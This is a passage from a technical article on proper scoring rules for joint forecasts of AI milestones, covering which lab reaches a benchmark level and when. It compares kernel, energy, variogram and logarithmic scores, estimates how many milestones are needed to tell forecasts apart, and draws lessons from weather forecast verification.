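Here *d*(*j*, *k*) is the distance between outcomes *j* and *k*. The first sum penalizes probability placed far from the truth, and the second reduces the loss when the forecast is spread out. The honest forecast above now has an expected loss of 5.4 − 2.7 = 2.7 months. The forecast that claimed certainty still has an expected loss of 4.2 months, because it has no spread and so gets no reduction.

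A rule of this form is a *kernel score*, and the table of distances is its kernel. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) lists the Brier score and the CRPS as kernel scores. The formula gives half the Brier score if every pair of different outcomes is at distance 1, and it gives the CRPS if the distance is the number of months between two dates. The logarithmic score is not a kernel score.

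Not every table of distances works. If a forecaster believes *q* and reports *p*, and D is the table, the expected cost of misreporting is

−½ (*p* − *q*)ᵀ D (*p* − *q*)

The rule is proper if this penalty is never negative, and strictly proper if it is also zero only when *p* = *q*. Mathematicians call a table with the first property *conditionally negative definite*, and one with both properties *strictly conditionally negative definite*. Waghmare and Ziegel state the result for outcomes of any kind, so a scorer can mix dates with company names.

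Hand-made distance tables can easily fail the test. Suppose a scorer has three periods and, to punish large misses, sets the distance between neighbouring periods at 1 and between the earliest and latest at 10. A forecaster who thinks the milestone is equally likely to come in the earliest or latest period, and certain not to come in the middle one, has an expected loss of 2.5 for reporting that belief but only 1 for claiming that the middle period is certain. With three evenly spaced periods, the rule is strictly proper only if the far distance is less than four times the near one.

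### How many months is a wrong company worth?

A kernel score for the running example requires a distance between every pair of its five outcomes. The periods are six months apart, and we assume that naming the wrong lab counts the same as being six months out. We treat "Neither in 2027" as a third date, six months after the second half, paired with a made-up company called "nobody" that is equally far from lab A and lab B.

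The scorer still has to combine the two kinds of error, and simply adding them is a mistake. With added distances, the score becomes the date score plus the company score, which can't tell the running example from its independent version. The remedy is to combine the errors as the two sides of a right-angled triangle:

*d* = √(months² + company²)

The wrong lab in the wrong half-year is then √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 months away instead of 12. The rule is strictly proper because every outcome is now a separate point in ordinary space. All losses below are in months.

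| What happens | Running example | Independent version | Both forecasts, if distances are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, first half | 3.24 | 3.37 | 4.07 |
| Lab B, first half | 4.44 | 4.27 | 5.27 |
| Lab A, second half | 2.54 | 2.37 | 2.87 |
| Lab B, second half | 3.03 | 3.17 | 4.07 |
| Neither in 2027 | 4.35 | 4.34 | 6.17 |
| **Expected loss** | **3.56** | **3.57** | **4.64** |

The forecast in the running example has its lowest loss if lab A wins in the second half. It gave that outcome a probability of only 0.15, but the cell is close to most of the others. The loss is highest if lab B wins in the first half, because the forecast gave that cell little probability and put a good deal on distant cells.

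The six-month penalty for naming the wrong company is the scorer's choice, and it can decide which forecaster scores better. Suppose lab A reaches the milestone in the first half. One forecaster was sure of the first half but split evenly between the labs, and another was sure of lab A but split evenly between the halves. The second forecaster's loss is 1.5 months. The first forecaster's loss is a quarter of the wrong-company penalty, so it is 0.25 months if the penalty is one month, 1.5 if it is six, and 6 if it is two years. The rule is strictly proper for every positive penalty, so strict propriety can't determine which penalty is right.

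How many months of date error a wrong company should count as depends on what the forecast is for. A government preparing for the first system that can find and exploit software flaws may care mostly about when it arrives, and could set the value at a month or two. An investor choosing between the labs would set it much higher. At zero, the rule ignores companies and becomes the CRPS for the date, and at very high values only the company matters. The scorer should publish the value with the question, because setting it after the outcome is known would let the scorer choose which forecaster wins.

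Scoring a capability level along with the date and the lab requires another exchange rate, between benchmark points and months. Suppose the outcome consists of the lab that builds the first model to reach 70%, the date it does so, and the best score any model has by the end of the year. If a wrong lab counts as six months and ten benchmark points count as three, a forecast of "lab A, March, 80%" made with certainty has a loss of √(4² + 6² + 3²) = 7.8 months when the outcome is "lab B, July, 70%". If a wrong lab counts as two months and ten points count as ten, the same forecast has a loss of 11.0 months.

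A scorer who draws the outcomes as a network still has to decide how much a wrong lab counts relative to a wrong half-year. The *resistance score* of Hilfiker and colleagues treats each link between two outcomes as a one-unit electrical resistor and uses the resistance between two outcomes as their distance. It has no settings, but the distances depend on which links the scorer draws. Suppose the scorer links neighbouring half-years of the same lab, the two labs within each half-year, and both second-half cells to "neither". Then a wrong lab in the first half and a wrong half-year for lab A are both at a distance of 8/11, so they count equally. Their *diffusion score* has a parameter for how much near misses count. At zero it equals the Brier score, and as the parameter grows, the score depends increasingly on whether the forecast favoured the right cluster of outcomes. In the limit it is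 no longer strictly proper, because moving probability within a cluster doesn't change the score.

Another logarithmic rule gives partial credit. It arranges outcomes as a tree, for example company first and then date, and gives the deeper branches less weight. Hilfiker and colleagues prove that it is strictly proper. If lab B wins in the second half and the date counts half as much as the company, the running example has a loss of 1.39 + ½ × 0.51 = 1.64 and the independent version has a loss of 1.81. The scorer has to decide whether company or date comes first. If the tree starts with the company, a forecast with the right date but the wrong company gets no credit.

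### Rules for several dates at once

The triangle rule is a version of the *energy score*, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed as a generalisation of the CRPS. For a forecast of several numbers, such as the dates on which each of five labs will reach a level, it is

ES(*F*, *y*) = E‖*X* − *y*‖^β − ½ E‖*X* − *X*′‖^β

where *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast *F*, *y* is the outcome, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. The exponent β lies between 0 and 2 and is usually 1. A forecaster with 1,000 simulated futures can compute it from those alone, by averaging the distances from the simulations to the outcome and between pairs of simulations.

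Its weakness is that it responds little to dependence between the quantities. In the table above, the running example's expected loss is only 0.013 months lower than the independent version's, on a loss of 3.56. With β = 2 the advantage disappears, because squaring the triangle distance turns it back into a plain sum, and the rule then scores only the forecast's averages.

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, introduced the *variogram score* to make dependence count for more. It compares the gap between each pair of quantities with the gap that the forecaster expected:

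VS(*F*, *y*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ (|*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|^*p* − E|*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ|^*p*)²

The weights *w*ᵢⱼ set how much each pair matters, and the exponent *p*, which is unrelated to the forecast probabilities also called *p*, is usually 0.5 or 1. For AI milestones, the gap could be the time between lab A and lab B reaching 70%, or between the first 70% score and the first 90% score. Because only gaps count, a forecaster who is exactly two years late on every date has a loss of zero.

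The variogram score's exponent, *p*, affects which joint forecasts it can separate. The momentum forecaster and the 50% forecaster have identical marginal forecasts but disagree about whether a fast start in 2027 would continue. If the two half-years and "not in 2027" are coded as 0, 6 and 12 months, both expect an average gap of 3.9 months, so the score can't separate them with *p* = 1. The same is true of any two forecasts with identical marginals when one milestone can't come before the other, because the average gap is then the difference between the average dates. With *p* = 0.5 the scores do differ. If models reach 70% in the first half and 90% in the second, the momentum forecaster's loss for that pair is 1.00 and the 50% forecaster's is 1.31.

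The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* reduces the forecast to its averages μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which holds the spread of each quantity and how each pair varies together:

DSS(*F*, *y*) = ln det Σ + (*y* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*y* − μ)

The first term penalises a vague forecast, and the second penalises an outcome far from the forecast's average, relative to its spread. If the forecast is a bell curve, the score equals the logarithmic score apart from constants. For other shapes it can be badly misleading. Suppose one person thinks a milestone will come in either January 2027 or January 2029, with equal chances, and another has a bell curve centred on January 2028 with a standard deviation of 12 months. If the milestone comes in January 2028, both get the same score, although the first person had ruled that month out.

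It is also a poor fit for AI milestones because it needs averages. No scorer can fairly assess an average date while the milestone may still be unreached, and companies have no average. A scorer could cap all dates at the evaluation date and code each company as a yes-or-no column, but the result would be even further from a bell curve.

### Building a score from parts

*Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two principles in its title generate most of these rules. A scorer can also use them to build new rules for a particular question.

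The first principle is to transform the forecast and the outcome in the same way, then apply a proper rule to the results. A transformation can keep the date and drop the company, replace the date with whether it falls by the end of June, or replace two dates with the gap between them. The new rule is proper for the same reason that a score stays proper when the scorer cuts off dates at an evaluation date. If the original rule is strictly proper, the new one is too when the transformation is one-to-one, meaning that the scorer could recover the full outcome from the transformed one. Neither dropping the company nor cutting off dates is one-to-one.

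The second principle is to add proper scores with fixed, nonnegative weights. The sum is proper, and it is strictly proper for the joint forecast if at least one part with a positive weight is. For example, a scorer could add a date score, a company score and a small multiple of the logarithmic score for all five cells. The date and company scores are easy to explain, and the logarithmic part gives forecasters an incentive to report the dependence between date and company honestly. If its weight is 0.01, that incentive is one hundredth as strong as under the logarithmic score alone.

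According to Pic and colleagues, any kernel score can be written as a sum of squared errors of transformed forecasts. They recommend several simple rules, each aimed at one feature, rather than a single strictly proper one, because readers can't tell from a single number what was wrong with the forecast.

If the weights depend on the outcome, forecasters can get a better expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a reviewer thinks a win by lab B would be more interesting and doubles the company part of the score if lab B wins. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 0.45 for lab A, 0.25 for lab B and 0.30 for neither gets the best expected score by reporting 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24.

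### Units

Adding scores with fixed weights preserves the incentive to forecast honestly, but the total may not be sensible, because a date score is in months and a company score has no unit. Suppose one forecaster has a date loss of 2.0 months and a company loss of 0.8, and another has 2.5 months and 0.2. The totals are 2.8 and 2.7, so the second forecaster leads. If the scorer measures dates in days, the totals are about 61 and 75, and the first leads. The choice of unit implicitly sets how much a month of date loss counts relative to company loss.

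Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, reject sums of this kind for that reason and multiply instead. They describe the dependence by its *copula*, which is what remains of a joint forecast after removing the marginal forecasts, and multiply a score for the copula by a score for the marginals. The ranking then doesn't depend on the unit. But each score has to be averaged before the two are multiplied, which is why their estimate subtracts the covariance between the two scores. If a scorer instead multiplies the two losses for each milestone, one loss weights the other by an amount that depends on the outcome. In the running example, multiplying the date's logarithmic loss by the company's Brier score would lead an otherwise honest forecaster to report 0.34, 0.30 and 0.35 for the dates instead of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

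Averaging over milestones causes a related problem even when every score is in months. *Choosing the right forecast* (Real World Data Science, 2023) explains that under many proper rules the size of the score grows with the uncertainty of the thing forecast, which Bolin and Wallin call *scale dependence*. A perfect forecaster whose forecasts are bell curves with standard deviations of 3 months for one milestone and 24 months for another has an expected CRPS of 1.7 months on the first and 13.5 on the second. The average therefore mostly reflects skill at the more uncertain milestone, which may not be the one of interest. The logarithmic score avoids this because changing from months to days adds the same constant to everyone's loss.

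### Which rules tell forecasts apart?

Under a strictly proper rule, the true forecast gets the best average score given unlimited data. Researchers have used simulations to test how well the rules work with limited data. They draw outcomes from a known distribution, score both that distribution and a deliberately wrong forecast, and count how often each rule gives the true one the better score.

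In early tests, the energy score responded weakly to wrong correlations. Pinson and Tastu (2013) tested it on pairs of normally distributed quantities and found that it changed by only 7% when a forecast treated a perfectly correlated pair as uncorrelated. Scheuerer and Hamill simulated 5 or 15 quantities and found their variogram score much more sensitive to wrong correlations. A case study of wind speeds at five wind parks in Colorado gave the same result. According to a later account of Scheuerer and Hamill's simulations, only the variogram score with *p* = 0.5 always ranked the forecasts correctly.

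Ziel and Berk repeated the first experiment and argued that the percentage change in a score is the wrong measure. In one setting the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecaster said 0.3. The energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. These percentages depend on how large each score was to begin with, and adding a constant to every score would change them without changing which forecaster wins. To measure how large the difference is relative to the noise, Ziel and Berk used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error.

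By that test the energy score did nearly as well as the others. With a true correlation of zero and 512 outcomes, its test statistic reached about 4, which is very strong evidence, when the forecast correlation was as low as −0.5 or as high as 0.4. The Dawid–Sebastiani score reached that level at −0.4 or 0.4, and the variogram score at −0.5 or 0.6. Another experiment, with 256 outcomes, tested six errors that were equally severe by the logarithmic score. The energy score detected all six, but the variogram score missed the error in which both averages were wrong by the same amount, as its formula implies.

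Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, used more realistic forecasts. They fitted eight statistical models to three sets of eight financial series (exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices) and treated each model in turn as the truth. For each date they drew 5,000 outcomes from the true model and counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. When the truth was one of the more elaborate models, a wrong model scored better 31–32% of the time under the variogram score with *p* = 0.5, and 39–42% of the time under the energy score and the variogram score with *p* = 1. Under the variogram score with *p* = 2, the figure was 50–54%, no better than chance.

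The same study supports Ziel and Berk's complaint about percentages. On a measure of how much worse the wrong models scored relative to the true one, the energy score averaged 1.23 and the variogram score with *p* = 2 averaged 78. The variogram score had by far the largest differences but was the least reliable rule, because a few extreme values produced those differences.

The logarithmic score is a good benchmark because, for a given number of outcomes, no test separates two fully specified distributions better than one based on their likelihoods. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) built 19 kinds of forecast error and sized each so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. They then measured how often the other rules detected the same errors, mostly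 with 30 outcomes. The CRPS column is an average over the separate quantities.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All averages too high | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| All spreads too narrow | 45% | 61% | 78% | 31% |
| No correlation, when all quantities are correlated | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| No correlation, when quantities are correlated in pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
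| One cluster of possible outcomes left out | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

A rule that could not detect errors would score 5%. To detect missing correlations as well as the logarithmic score does, the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes. The Dawid–Sebastiani score does best, but the simulated data followed bell curves, which is the case it suits. The last row is a concern for AI forecasting. Many people think that progress will either accelerate sharply or stall, which makes two clusters of dates, and none of the four rules is likely to detect that a forecast leaves one out.

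In Marcotte and colleagues' test on simulated solar power data, removing all the correlations from a forecast lowered a power company's profit by 2.3%. The CRPS detected this error 5% of the time, while the energy and variogram scores detected it every time. Adding a constant to every value lowered the profit by 5.1%. The CRPS always detected that error, but the energy score detected it 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%. So a scorer who can't use the logarithmic score is better off combining the CRPS with the energy or variogram score than using any of them alone.

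Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found the same weakness in a generative AI model they trained to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. They drew 500 simulated outcomes for each of 184 start dates. The model beat a forecast made of random draws from past years at every lead time from two to twelve weeks when each gauge was scored separately with the CRPS, but it did worse than those draws at every lead time on the variogram score.

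They then shuffled the 500 values at each gauge separately, which leaves each gauge's forecast unchanged but destroys any connection between gauges. Shuffling changed the variogram score substantially but the energy score only slightly, so the energy score alone would have given little sign of a problem. More training data didn't seem to close the gap between the two kinds of skill. In an artificial weather system, the gap remained with training records from under one year to 170 years long.

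The shuffling test suits AI milestones well because it needs no second forecaster. Shuffling the dates and companies in the running example, while keeping the probability of "neither" unchanged, gives the independent version. A scorer can do this to every joint forecast and compare the scores before and after. If the shuffled forecasts score better over many milestones, the forecaster's ideas about which lab is more likely when the date is early are making the forecasts worse.

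### How many milestones would it take?

A simulator can draw as many outcomes as a test requires, but AI milestones arrive slowly, so the scorer has to know how many outcomes are needed to detect a real difference. The scorer can work this out with the method Marcotte and colleagues used, and the running example has all the necessary numbers.

If the running example is right, its logarithmic loss is on average 0.023 lower than the independent version's. Its loss is 0.336 lower when lab B wins in the second half, but 0.357 higher when lab B wins in the first half. For a single milestone, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.21, about nine times the average difference.

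The average over *n* independent milestones has a standard error of 0.21/√*n*. Suppose the scorer wants a 5% chance of a false alarm, on a one-sided test, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The average advantage then has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors, which gives

*n* = (2.49 × 0.21 / 0.023)² ≈ 520

with unrounded inputs. The State of AI Report makes up to ten predictions a year, so at its pace 520 would take more than fifty years.

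The other rules can go through the same calculation. Here the energy score is the triangle rule, with a wrong company worth six months.

| Rule | Expected loss, running example | Advantage over independent version | Advantage as share of loss | Milestones needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 1.52 | 0.023 | 1.5% | 520 |
| Brier score, five cells | 0.765 | 0.007 | 1.0% | 555 |
| Energy score | 3.56 months | 0.013 months | 0.4% | 555 |
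| Date and company scores added | 4.64 months | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

The energy score's advantage looks only a quarter as large as the logarithmic score's, but the energy score needs only 7% more milestones. Ziel and Berk's objection to percentages therefore holds in this small example too. Changing the number of months that a wrong company counts for doesn't affect the 555 milestones the energy score needs, because it changes the signal and the noise in the same proportion.

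Larger errors can be detected with far fewer milestones. About a dozen would be enough to show that the bold forecaster who put 0.90 on lab A in the first half and 0.025 on each other cell was wrong. A stronger dependence would also be easier to detect. If the true probabilities were 0.40 for lab A and 0 for lab B in the first half, and 0.05 and 0.25 in the second, the marginal forecasts would still be the same, but about 15 milestones would be enough to show that a forecaster who assumed independence was wrong. The sample of 520 is needed to detect a mild dependence, but a scorer with 30 milestones can still test whether forecasters have missed a strong one.

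These numbers assume that the milestones are independent, but one strong model can reach many of them at once. If milestones come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the scorer needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many milestones, or about 1,450 instead of 520. With a correlation of 1, each group counts as a single milestone, so the scorer needs 5,200.

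## What can be learned from how weather forecasts are scored?

Unlike AI forecasters, weather forecasters get new outcomes every day. They have also argued about scoring for much longer, and already have names for several of the mistakes that people now make with AI forecasts.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He made 2,803 forecasts, and 96.6% of them were right. After he published this figure, G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone who had forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the counts.

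| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

A *skill score* builds Gilbert's objection into the grade by comparing the forecaster with a reference:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average loss) / (reference's average loss)

This form applies to rules that give a perfect forecast a loss of zero. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the reference, and negative for one that does worse. If each wrong forecast counts as a loss of 1, Finley's total loss is 95 and the "no tornado" reference's is 51, so his skill is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives his skill as 0.36 against a reference that issues the same number of tornado forecasts at random. The choice of reference therefore determines whether his forecasts look worse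 than useless or fairly good.

Finley did know something about when tornadoes would come. When he forecast a tornado, one came 28% of the time, and when he didn't, one came 0.85% of the time. If he had stated those two figures as probabilities, his average Brier score would have been 0.0153, against 0.0179 for someone who always gave the overall frequency of 1.8%, which is a skill of 0.14. This slightly overstates his skill, because the two probabilities come from the same data used to score them. But he had to say yes or no, and a yes that is right 28% of the time looks like a mistake.

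### What could the reference be for an AI milestone?

The usual reference in meteorology is the long-run frequency of the event at that place and time of year. A milestone that nobody has reached yet has no such frequency, so the scorer has to construct a reference and can easily choose one that overstates the forecaster's skill. The running example has an expected logarithmic loss of 1.52 if its probabilities are right. Under the same probabilities, a reference that gives 0.90 to "neither" and 0.025 to each of the other four cells has an expected loss of 2.61, which makes the forecaster's skill 42%. A reference that gives 0.30 to "neither" and splits the rest equally among the other cells has an expected loss of 1.58, which reduces the skill to 4%.

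A sensible reference forecast for the date probably comes from extrapolating the benchmark's past trend, with a spread based on how far similar extrapolations have missed. For the company, the reference could be each lab's share of past records on comparable benchmarks. Both are crude, but a forecaster who can't beat them hasn't added much. A market price or crowd forecast from the day the question opened is a harder test, where one exists. The scorer has to save any reference before the outcome is known.

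A skill score can also be improper even if the rule underneath it is proper, as Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) warn in *Verification*. Suppose the reference gives a milestone 20% and a forecaster believes 40%. The reference's Brier loss is 0.64 if the milestone comes and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing the forecaster's loss by the reference's makes errors count sixteen times as much when the milestone doesn't come. The forecaster then gets the best expected skill by reporting 4%. Adding up the losses over many questions before dividing reduces the problem, but with ten independent milestones like this one the best report is still 33%.

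Subtracting the reference's loss instead of dividing by it removes the problem completely, because a forecaster's report cannot change the reference's loss. AI forecasters have only a handful of outcomes to score, so publishing the difference seems better than publishing the ratio.

### The double penalty

Suppose a weather model forecasts a thunderstorm over one town at three o'clock, and the storm hits the next town at four. A scorer who checks each town and hour separately counts two errors, a false alarm and a miss. A model that forecast no storm would have only one error, the miss. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*.

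*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a paper on AI weather models, calculates the squared error from forecasting a storm in the wrong place. It treats the storm as a wave of height *A* that the forecast shifts by an angle δ, which gives an average loss of *A*²(1 − cos δ). Leaving the wave out gives a loss of *A*²/2, so forecasting it gives a lower loss only if the shift is less than a sixth of a wavelength. If a storm system has a wavelength of 200 km, a model that misplaces it by 50 km would have scored better by omitting it. The same 50 km error hardly matters for a weather pattern that spans a continent.

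Blurring is a compromise between forecasting the storm and omitting it. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, shows that when a forecast has a correlation of *r* with the actual weather, its squared error is lowest if it varies *r* times as much as the weather does. At a correlation of 0.6, the best-scoring forecast has 60% of the real variability. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting Through a Modified Spherical Harmonic Loss Function* (2025) points out that AI weather models trained on squared error learn to blur in this way, which makes their forecasts unrealistically smooth.

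A forecast of an AI milestone can be right about the event but wrong about both the quarter and the lab. Suppose one forecaster is certain that lab A will reach 70% on a benchmark in the second quarter of 2027. A second says that no lab will reach it that year, and a third gives an equal chance to all eight combinations of lab and quarter. Lab B then reaches 70% in the third quarter. The table shows each forecaster's total Brier loss under five different sets of yes-or-no questions.

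| What the scorer asks | Certain of lab A, second quarter | Certain of no lab in 2027 | Equal chance for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab in each quarter | 2 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Any lab, in each quarter | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Each lab, in the whole year | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Any lab, in the whole year | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any lab, *by the end of* each quarter | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |

The forecaster who predicted that nothing would happen scores better than the one whose date was off by one quarter, unless the scorer ignores both details or asks whether the milestone was reached by each date. Forecasting sites often run a separate question for each company and deadline, so this can easily happen in a real track record. The last row shows the ranked probability score, which counts the missed quarter only once.

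The double penalty is partly a fault in how weather maps are scored, because it favors blurred maps, which show weather that can't occur. For a table of probabilities, it mostly isn't a fault. A forecaster who doesn't know which lab will reach a milestone, or in which quarter, is being honest by spreading the probability, and a 1/8 chance in each cell doesn't mean that an eighth of a milestone will happen there. The double penalty seriously hurts forecasts that commit to a single path, such as the *AI 2027* scenario, when a grader goes through them item by item.

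### Neighbourhoods and objects

*Neighbourhood methods* relax the demand for an exact location. The best known is the fractions skill score, which compares the share of grid squares around each point where the forecast has rain with the share where rain fell. The formula, as *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) gives it, amounts to

FSS = 1 − Σ (*F*ᵢ − *O*ᵢ)² / Σ (*F*ᵢ² + *O*ᵢ²)

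where *F*ᵢ and *O*ᵢ are the forecast and observed shares around point *i*. Here 1 is the best score and 0 the worst.

If the neighbourhood of a quarter includes the quarters on either side, the forecast that lab A would reach the milestone in the second quarter would have scored 0.67 had lab A reached it in the third. Lab B reached it instead, so the forecast scores 0, the same as forecasting nothing. Unlike quarters, companies are neighbours only if the scorer decides to pool them. Pooling the two labs brings the score back to 0.67, but the score then no longer measures whether the forecast named the right lab. Pooling makes sense when the user doesn't care which of the two is first, for instance because the same regulator oversees both.

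The fractions skill score isn't safe to use as a target for forecasters either. Its denominator includes the forecast, and Antonio shows that in many situations forecasters can raise their score by predicting too much rain. If the shares vary about as much as their average and the correlation between forecast and observed shares is 0.5, the score peaks when the forecast frequency is 30% above the true one. In that case, an AI version would encourage people to predict about 30% more milestones than they expect. Antonio recommends the score only when the scorer first removes any difference in overall frequency, for example by comparing the wettest 5% of the forecast map with the wettest 5% of the observed one.

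Pic and colleagues offer a proper alternative that scores the expected share for a patch of the map against the observed share by squared error, without dividing by anything. When they added random noise to a correct forecast at every grid point, patch scores penalized the noise less than point-by-point scores did. But patch scores ignore differences within a patch, so a forecast can be badly wrong at every point and still get a perfect score if the errors cancel. Pic and colleagues therefore recommend using patch scores only alongside others.

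*Object-based methods* identify whole storms and then compare their features. The standard example is the structure–amplitude–location score, or SAL, which separately measures errors in the size and shape of the rain areas, the total amount of rain, and where the rain fell. For a milestone, the counterparts might be whether the event happened, when, and at which lab. The forecast of lab A in the second quarter gets the event right, the date wrong by a quarter and the lab wrong, which is much more useful than "2".

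SAL was designed for single forecasts, and the version for ensembles is not proper. Pic and colleagues attribute this to putting the ensemble's mean into formulas for which the mean isn't the best answer. The amplitude component, for example, is the difference between forecast and observed rain, divided by the average of the two. Suppose 10 mm and 30 mm of rain are equally likely. An honest ensemble has half its members at each value and a mean of 20 mm. The size of its error is 0.67 if 10 mm falls and 0.40 if 30 mm falls, which averages 0.53. An ensemble with every member at 10 mm has an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.50, so the false forecast scores better. Scoring the total amount by squared error would fix this component.

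Another family of methods stretches and shifts the forecast map until it matches the observed one, then grades the forecast by how much distortion that required. The pace multiplier in the AI Futures Project's review of *AI 2027* is a simple version, since it stretches the scenario's timeline. This approach describes errors well, but like SAL it needs to be used alongside a proper score if forecasters are competing.

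### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case and the 2008 financial crisis to illustrate that the public judges forecasters mostly after a disaster, which makes always predicting disaster a worthwhile strategy.

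They tested this on 10,000 simulated outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew everything knowable about each case. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| | Best-informed forecaster | Extremist |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all outcomes | 0.64 | 2.51 |
| Average error, highest 5% of outcomes | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Logarithmic score, all outcomes | 1.22 | 5.90 |
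| Logarithmic score, highest 5% of outcomes | 2.30 | 1.88 |

Someone who looked only at the extreme cases would choose the worse forecaster. The effect is strongest when the outcome is hard to predict. When the simulated forecasters had good information, the extremist scored worse on the extreme cases too.

Grading only the milestones that AI has reached is the same mistake. When a scorer weights a proper score by the outcome, forecasters do best by multiplying their probabilities by the same weights and rescaling them to add up to 1. Leaving out unreached milestones gives "neither" a weight of zero, so the forecaster in the running example does best by reporting 0.43, 0.14, 0.21 and 0.21 for the four wins and 0 for "neither". Articles about who saw a breakthrough coming and year-end reviews of the biggest surprises also grade only reached milestones, though informally.

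*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a commercial example, in which a shop sells out of strawberries by midday and the manager asks whether anyone had forecast it. Selecting past cases by outcome makes even a well-calibrated forecast look too low on the busiest days. According to Lerch and colleagues, selecting cases by the forecast is harmless, so a reviewer may fairly take every milestone that someone rated at least 70% likely and check how many were reached.

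Proper scores such as the threshold-weighted CRPS can emphasise important outcomes. With all the weight on high values, it put the extremist back in last place in the simulation, at 0.575 against 0.018. A score based only on the forecast *given* the event can also be proper, but Allen (2023) notes in *Weighted scoringRules* that it ignores the probability of the event itself. Two people who both give lab A a 64% chance of being first, if anyone reaches the milestone, would tie even if one thinks the milestone is 5% likely and the other 95%.

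Weighting a scoring rule to emphasize certain outcomes may not be worth the trouble. Lerch and colleagues tested whether weighted rules distinguish a true forecast from a false one more reliably than ordinary rules do. They generally found no gain, and for the far tail the plain logarithmic score did much better.

### Warnings with levels

Many weather services publish a warning level instead of a probability, and users act on that level. AI companies similarly rate a model's risk as medium or high, so forecasts of those ratings raise the same scoring problem.

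Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts based on fixed risk measures*, begin with targets at their employer, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. For fire weather, the Bureau aimed each year to warn of at least 70% of events in every region and to keep false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. A forecaster trying to meet both targets would start the year by warning whenever the chance of an event was above roughly 30%. If too many warnings had been false alarms by the last months, and the 70% target was safe, the best strategy would be to warn only when an event was nearly certain, even though the danger to the public had not changed.

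The critical success index, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, has a similar defect. A forecaster maximizes this index by warning when the event's probability exceeds hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), which is 19% with Finley's counts. A more accurate forecaster should wait for a higher probability, up to 50%, so the probability that a warning implies depends on who issues it.

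Under their replacement, the warning service chooses in advance the thresholds between levels, a weight for each threshold, and a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For each threshold, the penalty is α times the weight for a miss and 1 − α times the weight for a false alarm. The forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by issuing the highest level whose probability of being reached or exceeded is more than 1 − α.

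In the grid of benchmark levels, the forecaster gave a 70% chance that some model would score at least 70% by the end of 2027 and a 35% chance that one would score at least 90%. With α = 0.75, where a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the forecaster should announce the 90% level, because 35% is more than 1 − α = 25%. With α = 0.5, they should announce the 70% level. Readers can therefore infer little about a forecaster's beliefs from a published level unless the forecaster also publishes α.

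Taggart and colleagues tried the rule on two years of daily rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, with thresholds at 50 mm and 100 mm, weights of 1 and 4, and α = 0.75. They compared an automatic system with the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand. The paper's counts give total penalties over 78,713 forecasts of 555 for the automatic system and 567 for the official forecasts, a difference that could easily be chance. But misses made up 87% of the automatic system's penalty and only 49% of the official one's. The meteorologists gave no warning in 13 of the 114 cases of very heavy rain, compared with 37 for the automatic system, but they raised far more false alarms.

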